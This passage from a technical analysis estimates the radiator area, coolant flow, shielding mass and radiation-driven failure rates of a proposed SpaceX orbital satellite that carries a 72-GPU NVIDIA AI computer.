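*P* is the net heat loss in watts, *A* is the emitting area in square meters, and *T* is the temperature of the surface in kelvins. The emissivity, *ε*, is the surface's output as a fraction of a perfect emitter's, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. *Ts* is the effective temperature of the surroundings. Empty space is cold enough to contribute almost nothing, so *Ts* mostly accounts for heat the radiator absorbs from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the satellite.

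Suppose the radiators average 330 K (57°C), near the middle of the 45 to 65°C range that SemiAnalysis expects for the ground rack's coolant. Each square meter of surface would emit 605 watts. If we ignore absorbed heat, AI1's reported average of 175 kW requires 289 square meters of surface. A flat panel emits from both faces, so 145 square meters of panel would be enough.

| Radiator temperature | Heat per m² of surface | Panel area for 175 kW | Panel area for 250 kW |
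| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 W | 212 m² | 302 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 605 W | 145 m² | 207 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 766 W | 114 m² | 163 m² |

The heat a radiator emits per unit area rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a radiator at 300 K needs 46 percent more area than one at 330 K to emit the same heat.

A 9U box and a 48U rack need the same radiators if they draw the same power and their coolant is at the same temperature. The box's own surface is too small to cool it. With a footprint of 1.28 square meters and a height of 40 cm, the box has an outer surface of about 4.4 square meters, which would radiate 2.7 kW at 330 K, or 1.5 percent of the heat. To radiate all 175 kW, the surface would have to reach about 670°C, slightly above the melting point of aluminum. The standard cabinet has more than twice the surface area but would radiate only about 6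 kW, so shrinking the package loses very little cooling.

### Heat from the Sun and the Earth

A black radiator panel that faces the Sun absorbs about 1,225 watts per square meter, slightly more than its two faces together emit at 330 K, so at that temperature it provides no cooling. A white coating that absorbs only 20 percent of sunlight reduces the absorbed heat to 272 watts per square meter, but such coatings darken with age. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun works better. In a dawn-dusk orbit the Sun stays on nearly the same side of the satellite, so SpaceX can mount the radiators at right angles to the solar arrays and keep them there.

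At 600 km, the Earth fills much of the sky, so its heat is harder to avoid than the Sun's. It emits an average of about 240 watts per square meter of infrared radiation, and a coating that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. If the panel is edge-on to both the Earth and the Sun, each face absorbs about 54 watts per square meter, as much as it would from surroundings at 180 K. This raises the panel area required to radiate 175 kW from 145 to 159 square meters. With one face toward the Earth, the required area would be 170 square meters.

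The satellite's own solar arrays also heat its radiators. If panels at 40°C filled a tenth of a radiator's view, they would add around 45 watts per square meter, nearly as much as the Earth does.

The heat a radiator absorbs offsets a larger share of its output when the radiator is cooler. A commenter on the forum version of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* calculated that a panel at 20°C emits 770 watts per square meter from its two faces and absorbs 248, for a net output of 522. That absorbed heat offsets a third of the panel's emission at 20°C, but would offset only a fifth at 57°C.

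A more complete model gives a larger radiator than these simple calculations. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) calculates 2,500 square meters of radiator for each megawatt of computing. For 175 kW, that is about 440 square meters of emitting surface, or 220 square meters of two-sided panel. The model accounts for absorbed heat, a partly blocked view of space and the power used by pumps and other equipment. This estimate is probably closer to what a real satellite would need, although SpaceX could reduce the area by designing the whole satellite around its radiators.

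### Whether 110 square meters is enough

The 110 square meters is almost certainly the area of one side of panels that emit heat from both sides. If it were the total emitting surface, the radiator would have to run at 109°C to shed the June average of 120 kW, even if it absorbed no heat from its surroundings, which is far too hot to cool chips. The table shows the average temperature that 110 square meters of two-sided panel would need at each power level SpaceX and others have given.

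| Heat load | Without absorbed heat | With heat from the Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 kW (June average) | 48°C | 56°C |
| 150 kW (June peak) | 67°C | 73°C |
| 175 kW (August average) | 80°C | 86°C |
| 250 kW (August peak) | 113°C | 118°C |

Based on the June figures, the panels would shed 121 kW at 57°C after allowing for the Earth's heat, almost exactly the planned average. They would run hotter at the 150 kW peak, which might be acceptable if the chips could tolerate warmer coolant for a while.

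The August figures raised the satellite's average power by 46 percent, to 175 kW, and don't fit the radiator SpaceX had already announced. That radiator would have to average 86°C, and the chips would be hotter still. SpaceX probably needs at least 160 square meters for the new average and about 230 for the peak. It may already have changed the design, but it hasn't published a new radiator area. As TechSpot points out, the required size is hard to judge without an official power figure for Kyber Galaxy. *Thermodynamics Does Not Care About Your Form Factor* (Cefalo, 2026) describes a familiar point in spacecraft programs when somebody finally asks where the heat will go, and the power increase raises the same question here.

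A battery can help with a peak in power, but storing the heat is much less practical. Wax that melts at the right temperature can absorb around 200 kJ per kilogram. Absorbing 75 kW for ten minutes would take 225 kg of wax, and four hours would take 5.4 tons. If the peaks last for hours, SpaceX has to size the radiators for 250 kW or slow the GPUs down. GeekRadar likewise says Kyber Galaxy could have enough electricity for a heavy job and still have to throttle it.

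### Coolant flow

To carry heat at a rate *P*, a loop needs a coolant flow of *P* / (*c* × Δ*T*), where *c* is the coolant's specific heat and Δ*T* is how much it warms in the computer. Water has a specific heat of 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree. With a 10-degree rise, the loop needs about 4.2 kg (4.2 liters) of water per second to carry 175 kW, and 6 kg per second to carry 250 kW. With a 20-degree rise, from 45 to 65°C, 2.1 kg per second would be enough for 175 kW.

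Turyshev estimates pump power as the pressure drop multiplied by the volume flow, divided by the pump's efficiency. With an assumed drop of 2 bar and an efficiency of 50 percent, pumping 4.2 liters per second takes 1.7 kW, or about 1 percent of the computer's power. But the pressure drop grows roughly with the square of the flow, so pump power grows roughly with the cube of the flow. Halving the temperature rise to 5 degrees would require twice the flow and raise the pump power to more than 13 kW.

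A larger rise in coolant temperature saves pumping power but makes the radiators less effective. If the coolant can't exceed 65°C, its average temperature is 55°C with a 20-degree rise and 60°C with a 10-degree rise. The 10-degree rise requires about 6 percent less radiator area.

Water flowing at 4.2 liters per second and a typical speed of 2 meters per second needs a pipe about 5 cm across, which holds 2.1 kg of water per meter. The supply and return pipes would hold about 20 kg of water if the radiators were 5 m from the computer, and over 80 kg if they were 20 m away. The position of the radiators therefore affects the mass of water much more than the height of the box does.

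### What tighter packing changes

A shorter box saves very little pipe. The standard rack's manifolds are a bit over 2 m tall, while those in a 9U box could be 40 cm, so the supply and return together might be 4 m shorter. At full flow through a 5 cm pipe, this would reduce the pressure drop by about 0.03 bar, out of the 2 bar assumed above. A wide box would lose much of that reduction because its manifolds would have to run sideways to reach all the trays. Most of the pressure drop is likely to be in the cold plates, couplings and radiator tubes.

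Tighter packing could instead raise the pressure drop by leaving room only for narrower pipes. For a given flow, making a pipe 20 percent narrower roughly triples the drop per meter. The designers would also have to fit the supply and return pipes around a midplane that covers much of the space between the trays.

At 175 kW, a package of 0.55 cubic meters produces about 320 kW of heat per cubic meter, three times as much as the standard cabinet. The GPUs themselves are no hotter, because a cold plate removes the same heat from the same chip in either box. The greater risk is to parts between the chips, such as voltage converters, connectors and memory, which have warmer components around them and less room for cooling hardware.

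Uneven flow can also create hot spots. If every GPU has its own branch of the loop, they all receive coolant at the same temperature, but the coolant in a branch with 20 percent less flow warms by 12.5 degrees instead of 10. Connecting two GPUs in series needs fewer pipes, which helps in a small box, but the second GPU receives coolant that the first has already warmed by about 5 degrees.

The lighter package also has less metal to absorb heat if a pump stops. Suppose the whole computer warms evenly and has an average specific heat of 500 joules per kilogram per degree. At 175 kW, the half-ton package would warm by 20 degrees in about 30 seconds, while the standard rack would take more than 100 seconds. The chips would heat up faster, since heat takes time to spread from them to the rest of the computer. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital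 Data Centers*, gives a margin of roughly one minute after a local loss of cooling. That is long enough for software to cut the GPUs' power and for a spare pump to start, but too short to wait for a decision from the ground.

SpaceX hasn't published how its redundant loops are arranged, and they could take several forms. Two pumps on one loop would take up little space, but a leak would drain the coolant from both. Two separate loops would survive a leak in one of them, but for either loop to cool every chip, each cold plate would need two sets of channels and connections. If each loop cooled half of the GPUs, the plumbing would be simpler, but one leak would disable half of a computer whose main advantage is that all 72 GPUs work together.

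### How warm the coolant can be

NVIDIA noted in July that the ground rack's 45°C inlet suits dry coolers, which are outdoor units that use air instead of evaporating water. In orbit, the same warm coolant allows smaller radiators. Near 330 K (57°C), each extra degree reduces the radiator area by about 1.2 percent. An older design with coolant averaging 27°C would need 46 percent more radiator area.

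The chip's maximum temperature limits how hot the radiators can run. Turyshev's *Orbital Data Centers* adds up the temperature differences from the chip through its package, the cold plate and the coolant loop to the radiator panel. With a radiator at 350 K (77°C), the chip must be hotter than 77°C by the sum of these differences. If a GPU drawing 1,800 watts runs 25 degrees hotter than its coolant (an illustrative figure), coolant at 62°C would put the chip at 87°C. At 2,300 watts, the same GPU would run 32 degrees hotter than the coolant, so the coolant would have to be 7 degrees cooler to keep the chip at 87°C. Lowering the GPUs' power limits therefore reduces the heat they produce and lets them tolerate warmer coolant.

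A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could make the radiators hotter than the coolant, but it would use far too much power here. Raising a 175 kW computer's heat from 330 to 400 K at half the ideal efficiency would take about 74 kW. The radiators could then be about 50 square meters smaller, but the satellite would need roughly 300 more square meters of solar panels.

### The dispute over cooling in orbit

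The best evidence for the critics is the International Space Station. Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that the station's main external cooling system cost up to $500 million and sheds about 70 kW through 422 square meters of radiator. That works out to 166 watts per square meter. The June version of AI1 would have to shed 1,090 watts per square meter, or 6.6 times as much.

Temperature explains part of the gap. The station's ammonia loops run only a few degrees above the freezing point of water because they cool cabins and equipment for a crew. A radiator at 330 K emits about twice as much heat from the same area, and the heat it absorbs from the Earth offsets a smaller share of that output. The rest of the gap would have to be closed by a better orbit, better panels or smaller safety margins.

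Mass is a more serious problem than area. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that radiators from the station's era shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, shedding 175 kW would take more than 13 tons of radiators, several times the estimated mass of the whole satellite. Forethought still considers cooling easier to solve than people commonly assume, because it expects carbon-fiber panels with special coatings to reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. That would reduce the radiators' mass to between 0.5 and 1 ton. Prototypes have shown the necessary material properties, but nobody has deployed such a radiator at the scale of an orbital data center. The panels are also passive, whereas AI1 uses pumped liquid.

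Radiator weight varies widely among other published designs. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* describes a 2 by 3 m radiator that weighs 5 kg and sheds about 2 kW, or 400 watts per kilogram. That is only 0.8 kg per square meter, which seems optimistic for a liquid-filled radiator that has to survive for years. Turyshev uses 2 to 10 kg per square meter, including the structure and puncture protection.

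If that range applies to the area of a two-sided panel, AI1's 160 square meters of radiators would weigh between 0.3 and 1.6 tons. At 5 kg per square meter, the value in Turyshev's later paper, they would weigh 0.8 tons, more than Kyber Galaxy. A 2.5-ton satellite with a half-ton computer has 2 tons left. A 250 kW solar array would take about 1 ton of that, even at an optimistic 1 kg per square meter. The radiators would take another 0.8 tons, leaving only 200 kg for the battery, pumps, thrusters, lasers and frame, so SpaceX needs lighter radiators or a satellite heavier than 2.5 tons.

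Protection against punctures is one reason that radiators are heavy. In Turyshev's model, the chance of completing a mission without a puncture is *e* to the power of −*φAT*, where *φ* is the number of punctures per square meter per year, *A* is the exposed area and *T* is the mission's length in years. With an assumed rate of one puncture per 1,000 square meters per year, a 160-square-meter radiator would have a 45 percent chance of lasting five years without one. If valves divided the radiator into eight sections that could each be shut off, the satellite would lose about 10 percent of its radiator area on average instead of risking all of its coolant, but the valves, sensors and extra pipes would add weight.

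Musk's reply to the critics is that SpaceX has done this before. According to Tom's Hardware, he said in March that the company "knows how to do heat rejection in space" and cited its 10,000-plus Starlink satellites as proof. TechSpot reports that AI1 borrows thermal technology from the newest Starlinks. This experience is good evidence that SpaceX can build cooling hardware cheaply and in large numbers, but weaker evidence that the design will work at 175 kW. A Starlink has much less heat to shed and spreads it over a flat body, while AI1 has to collect it from half a cubic meter.

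SpaceX also advertises that cooling in orbit uses about a tenth of the power it uses on the ground, since a satellite needs no chillers, cooling towers or fans. That is plausible compared with a data center that uses chillers, but less convincing for Vera Rubin, which can run without chillers on Earth too. If pumps and dry coolers used 4 percent of a ground system's power and the satellite's pumps used 1 percent, cooling in orbit would use about a quarter as much power. The claim also covers only the power to run the cooling system, not the mass of the radiators.

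Independent calculations support SpaceX on the basic physics. In *Cooling in space*, Angeris (2026) finds that radiators at 330 K would need about 22 percent of the area of the solar panels that power the computer, assuming the panels produce 150 watts per square meter and the radiators emit from one side. At the 250 watts per square meter reported for AI1's panels, the figure rises to 37 percent, so the radiators would still be much smaller than the solar array. IBM quotes the engineer Andrew McCalip, who thinks physics "doesn't immediately kill" orbital data centers but calls the economics savage. That seems about right for AI1's cooling, since radiators of the necessary size are possible, but SpaceX hasn't shown that it can make them light enough for the satellite it has described.

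*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a rival design that avoids pumped liquid by spreading the chips over thousands of solar panels and radiating their heat from the back of each one. The panels would ideally stay at 20 to 30°C and shed 370 watts per square meter from one side. At that rate, 175 kW would need about 470 square meters, less than half of the roughly 1,000 square meters that a 250 kW array of ordinary silicon cells would cover. But chips spread over hundreds of square meters would be much too far apart for NVLink's copper connections. SpaceX and NVIDIA have chosen to keep all 72 GPUs within about a meter of each other, which requires pumps, pipes and separate radiators.

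## Radiation, failures and the loss of hands-on repair

Keeping all 72 GPUs in one small box makes them depend on the same coolant supply and midplane, and nobody can reach either after launch. Operators on the ground expect to replace failed parts, but a satellite has to keep running on the parts that still work. Radiation also causes faults that are much rarer in a data center.

### How technicians repair the ground rack

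When a compute tray fails in a standard NVL72, a technician takes it offline, pulls it out of the front and slides in a spare. Quick-disconnect couplings seal the coolant lines as the tray comes out. The other trays can keep running, because NVIDIA designed the rack to work when partly full.

The cable-free Vera Rubin tray is also easier to service. NVIDIA removed its internal hoses and gave it separate front and rear bays. It says the new design makes servicing up to 18 times faster. That figure seems to compare the old and new assembly times, so it probably doesn't include finding the fault or fetching the spare.

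Parts behind the trays are harder to replace. A technician can swap one of the four NVLink cable cartridges or a leaking hose, but each of these parts serves many trays, so replacing one probably interrupts much of the rack.

Some of the rack's repair features don't need a technician. The switches can route traffic around a failed switch, the GPUs test themselves when idle, and each GPU can repair some faults in its on-chip memory. They would be even more useful in orbit. Kyber Galaxy uses the same processors, so it could keep these features, though NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that it does.

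### What giving up repair saves and costs

To pull out a tray, a technician needs clear space as long as the tray. At the dimensions assumed earlier for Kessel, the space for all 27 trays totals 0.42 cubic meters, equal to the volume of the trays themselves. On a satellite, designers could use that space for pumps, batteries or folded panels. They could also replace the quick-disconnect couplings with permanent joints, which are less likely to leak but would make it harder to swap a bad blade during testing.

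Leaving out repair also saves a lot of mass. In the paper on maintenance, Turyshev gives 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt for an orbital data center without a servicing system, and 50 to 75 kg for one with robots, spares and reserve capacity. The difference is about 16 kg per kilowatt, or 2.8 tons for a 175 kW computer. AI1's total mass may be only about 2.5 tons, so a satellite of that size couldn't carry its share of a servicing system.

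Without hands-on repair, failures accumulate. In Turyshev's model, each megawatt of computing needs about 70 repairs a year, which scales to 12 a year for AI1. That count covers the whole spacecraft, including parts such as pumps and batteries. The model also includes more than 320 planned replacements per megawatt each year, mostly to keep the hardware up to date. SpaceX could avoid those by replacing whole satellites after a few years.

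Turyshev warns that if designers ignore maintenance at the start, robots may not be able to reach the replaceable parts. Kyber Galaxy's blades could have this problem if SpaceX fills the space in front of them. SpaceX hasn't announced any plan to repair AI1 in orbit.

### Which failures the computer could survive

The table assumes that NVIDIA's rerouting works in orbit as it does on the ground, and that the switch blades have four chips each, like the standard trays.

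| Failure | GPUs still usable | Other losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One GPU | 71 | None |
| One CPU | 70 | None |
| One compute blade | 68 | None |
| One switch blade | 72 | 11 percent of every GPU's NVLink bandwidth |
| Leak that valves can confine to one blade | 68 | Some coolant |
| Leak in a shared pipe with no backup loop | 0 | The whole computer |
| One broken pair of wires in the midplane | 72 | 1.4 to 2.8 percent of one GPU's NVLink bandwidth |
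| Large crack or short circuit in the midplane | Possibly 0 | Possibly the whole computer |

One failed GPU can reduce the system's capacity by more than one GPU. If each copy of an AI model needs eight GPUs, the full system can run nine copies. After one failure it can run only eight, with seven working GPUs left over as spares. A model spread across all 72 GPUs would stop until the operator rearranged it to fit on fewer. A CPU failure is worse because each CPU serves two GPUs.

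Each GPU connects to all nine switch blades, so losing one blade would cut every GPU's bandwidth from 3.6 to 3.2 TB/s. On the ground this lasts until someone swaps the tray, but in orbit it would be permanent.

On Earth, a coolant leak collects in a drip pan and sets off an alarm. In a vacuum, leaked coolant boils away or freezes, and even a slow leak matters because nobody can refill the loop. A leak of 10 grams a day would lose 18 kg in five years. If the radiators were 5 m from the computer, that would be nearly all the water in the main pipes.

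Heating and cooling can crack solder joints, because a chip and the board beneath it expand by different amounts and strain the solder between them. *Space Hardware Failure Rate Multiplier*, an unsigned online estimate, puts the resulting failures at 0.1 to 0.6 percent of hardware a year for temperature swings of 20 to 30 degrees, and about 5 percent for swings of 60 degrees. Its figures imply around 5,700 cycles a year, or one per orbit. AI1 would pass through only about 1,400 eclipses a year in a dawn-dusk orbit, so eclipses should cause about a quarter as much wear as the estimate assumes.

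If SpaceX pauses the GPUs in shadow to save battery mass, each eclipse will cause a larger temperature swing. Changes in the GPUs' workload add temperature cycles, as they do on the ground. A cracked joint usually disables one GPU or one converter, so the rest of the system could keep running.

The midplane is the hardest part to replace, even on the ground, because a technician would have to disconnect all 27 blades first. It is less likely to fail than most parts because it is a passive board. A single broken trace or worn contact does little harm, because each GPU has 72 pairs of wires, two to each switch chip. A crack across many layers could cut off whole blades. Neither company has said whether the board also carries power, but if it does, a short circuit could shut down the whole system. If the board passes its tests before launch, the main risk is damage from launch vibration or later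 temperature changes.

### How many GPUs would be left after five years

Nobody has published a failure rate for Rubin GPUs in orbit. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev uses illustrative rates of 10 and 20 percent a year for the permanent loss of a whole node, from causes that include radiation, debris and failed thrusters. The example here assumes the same rates for single GPUs.

If each GPU fails independently at a rate *λ* per year, the expected number still working after *t* years is 72 × *e* to the power of −*λt*. At a rate of 10 percent a year, an average of 65 GPUs would still work after one year, 53 after three and 44 after five. Because failures are random, the number would vary between satellites, but most would have between 40 and 48 working GPUs after five years.

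| Failure rate per GPU | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 5 years if one dead GPU disables its blade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 percent a year | 66 | 62 | 40 |
| 10 percent a year | 53 | 44 | 10 |
| 20 percent a year | 40 | 26 | 1 |

The 3 percent row uses the upper end of the target range in Turyshev's maintenance paper for the catastrophic loss of a 100 kW node. The last column shows how much fault isolation matters. At 10 percent a year, the satellite would keep 44 GPUs if each could fail alone, but only 10 if each failure also disabled the other three GPUs on its blade.

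On the ground, the same 10 percent annual failure rate would mean about 36 replacements over five years, and the rack would stay nearly full. In orbit, the satellite would average 57 working GPUs over that time. Turyshev's formula gives a 27 percent penalty per unit of computing compared with no failures.

As GPUs fail, the surviving ones could use the freed power to make up some of the lost performance. If everything else draws 50 kW of AI1's 175 kW average, about 125 kW is left for the GPUs. That is enough to run each GPU at its 2,300-watt limit once only 54 of the 72 remain. The gain would be modest because performance rises more slowly than power, and the aging solar array may no longer supply the full 175 kW.

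### Bit flips and cumulative damage

A fast particle that passes through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge. The charge can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip, an error called a single-event upset. The chip may go on using the wrong value until something corrects or overwrites it, according to movetheneedle.news' *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026).

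Memory with error-correcting codes stores extra bits that let it find and fix most bit flips. Flips inside the arithmetic and control circuits are harder to catch and can produce a wrong answer with no warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

A single bit flip can affect many results because a fault in a shared part of an AI chip, such as its scheduler, can spread to many of its processing units, according to *Safe-NEureka* (2026). The paper also gives a rate of 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ flips per bit per day for one older type of memory in a much higher orbit. If the 162 MB of shared cache in each Vera CPU were equally sensitive, the 36 CPUs would have about 220 flipped bits a day, so error correction is essential. The real rate could be very different in a lower orbit and with newer chips.

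Radiation also does damage that builds up over years. It traps charge in a chip's insulating layers, which changes how the transistors switch, and knocks atoms out of place. Engineers measure the total ionizing dose in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram.

A single particle can destroy a chip. In a latch-up, a particle opens an unintended path between the power supply and ground, and the current can burn out the circuit unless something cuts the power quickly. *Space Hardware Failure Rate Multiplier* treats this as the largest and most uncertain space-specific risk.

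Spacecraft designers traditionally use radiation-hardened chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that Starlink satellites have some, but rules them out for AI in orbit because they cost too much and are several generations behind. A system with 72 Rubin GPUs therefore has to rely mainly on ordinary commercial silicon, plus shielding and error recovery.

### What NVIDIA has claimed

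TechSpot reports that NVIDIA describes Kyber Galaxy as radiation-tolerant, able to recover from bit flips and built with low-outgassing materials. NVIDIA also calls it "space-qualified" on its product page, but there is no dose limit, error rate or test result on that page or in the TechSpot and GeekRadar reports.

The company was similarly brief in March, when it announced an earlier orbital product, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module. Jensen Huang said that "Thor is radiation approved," according to Mobility Engineering's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026). Thor is a smaller chip for robots, vehicles and satellites, so its approval is weak evidence that Rubin can tolerate radiation.

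On recovery, GeekRadar points out that a customer also needs to know how often the computer has to stop. NVIDIA hasn't published that either.

Outgassing is the release of vapor from plastics, adhesives and resins in a vacuum. The vapor can condense on radiators and solar cells and darken them. A common NASA screening limit allows 0.1 percent of a material's mass to condense on a cool surface during a test. If the package contained 50 kg of such materials, all exactly at the limit, 50 grams could condense, enough to cover 100 square meters with a film about half a micrometer thick. Sealing the package would keep most of the vapor inside.

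### Tests of AI chips in 2025 and 2026

In the most relevant published test, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues exposed Google's Trillium TPU (a data-center AI chip) and its host computer to a 67 MeV proton beam (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025). They estimated that hardware shielded by the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminum in a sun-synchronous orbit would receive 150 rads a year, or 750 rads over five years.

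The chip's high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive to cumulative dose. It began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, which would take 13 years to accumulate in orbit. Everything else worked up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested, and no part failed permanently from the dose.

Errors were more of a concern. The TPU gave a silent wrong result about once per 17 rads, or nine times a year in orbit. If the chip handles one request a second, that is around one error per 3 million requests, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider probably acceptable for running models. They want more study before using such chips for training, where an undetected error can spoil later work.

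Google's intended orbit is close to AI1's, so the rates give a rough idea of what 72 GPUs might face. If each Rubin GPU were as sensitive as a Trillium, the satellite would produce about 640 silent errors a year. Processor faults crashed or restarted the host computer about once per 450 rads, and memory faults did so about once per 400 rads. At the same rates, a system with 36 CPUs would crash about 26 times a year. Even if each crash stopped the whole system for half an hour, the satellite would lose only 0.15 percent of its time. Rubin has different circuits and much more silicon per package than a typical chip, so its real rates could be several times higher or lower.

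A radiation fault can also keep producing wrong answers. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, tested a small AI accelerator on a programmable chip while it sorted images into categories. In one event it gave 39 wrong answers in a row, each time naming a category that none of the test images belonged to. It kept working at normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. Although this wasn't a data-center chip, the result suggests that a satellite should regularly run requests with known answers, because ordinary health checks may miss such faults.

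Proton tests leave out the heaviest cosmic-ray particles, which deposit far more energy than protons and are more likely to cause latch-up. SpaceWar reports that a NASA-sponsored heavy-ion test caused no destructive events in EdgeCortix's Sakura II. The result is encouraging, but the Sakura II is a low-power AI chip, and other designs can react very differently.

Too few GPUs have flown in orbit to establish a failure rate for 72 that have to work together for years. NVIDIA says its Hopper GPUs, the data-center generation before Blackwell, have been used there. SoftwareSeni's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Space-1* reports that the startup Starcloud has also chosen commercial GPUs, and that its chief executive, Philip Johnston, confirmed that an A6000 GPU on an earlier mission failed during or soon after launch. The timing makes launch vibration as plausible a cause as radiation.

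### Shielding a smaller box

A shield's mass is its area times its thickness times its density. Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter.

| Enclosure | Outer surface | Mass of 10 mm aluminum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard cabinet | 9.7 m² | 262 kg |
| Box 9U tall, one-third of the rack's volume | 4.4 m² | 119 kg |
| Box 16U tall, same volume, ordinary rack footprint | 4.0 m² | 108 kg |

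The smaller package saves about 140 kg because of its smaller volume. Its flatter shape slightly increases the shielding needed, because a 9U box has more surface area than a 16U box of the same volume.

Even 119 kg of shielding is a lot for a satellite that may have only about 200 kg left after the computer, solar array and radiators. The shielding could add less than 119 kg, because the enclosure's walls and anything around the enclosure count toward the 10 mm. A 3 mm copper cold plate shields one side of a chip about as well as 10 mm of aluminum, and tightly packed blades shield one another. SpaceX might also accept a thinner shield, since Google's memory tolerated more than twice the five-year dose.

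Thicker shielding helps much less against fast particles. Ten millimeters of aluminum stops protons up to roughly 50 MeV, but stopping 100 MeV protons takes about 37 mm. A shield that thick around the 9U box would weigh 440 kg, nearly as much as the computer. Many cosmic rays have enough energy to pass through a meter of aluminum.

*Orbital Data Centers Have a Silicon Problem Nobody Is Pricing* makes the same distinction. The essay accepts that ordinary chips can survive the cumulative dose at 550 km, but argues that shielding can't solve single cosmic-ray strikes. Extra metal can even add to the strikes, because a cosmic ray that hits a nucleus in the shield produces a spray of secondary particles. The essay considers an orbit that stays away from the poles. AI1's orbit would pass close to them, where the Earth's magnetic field deflects fewer particles, so strikes should be more frequent.
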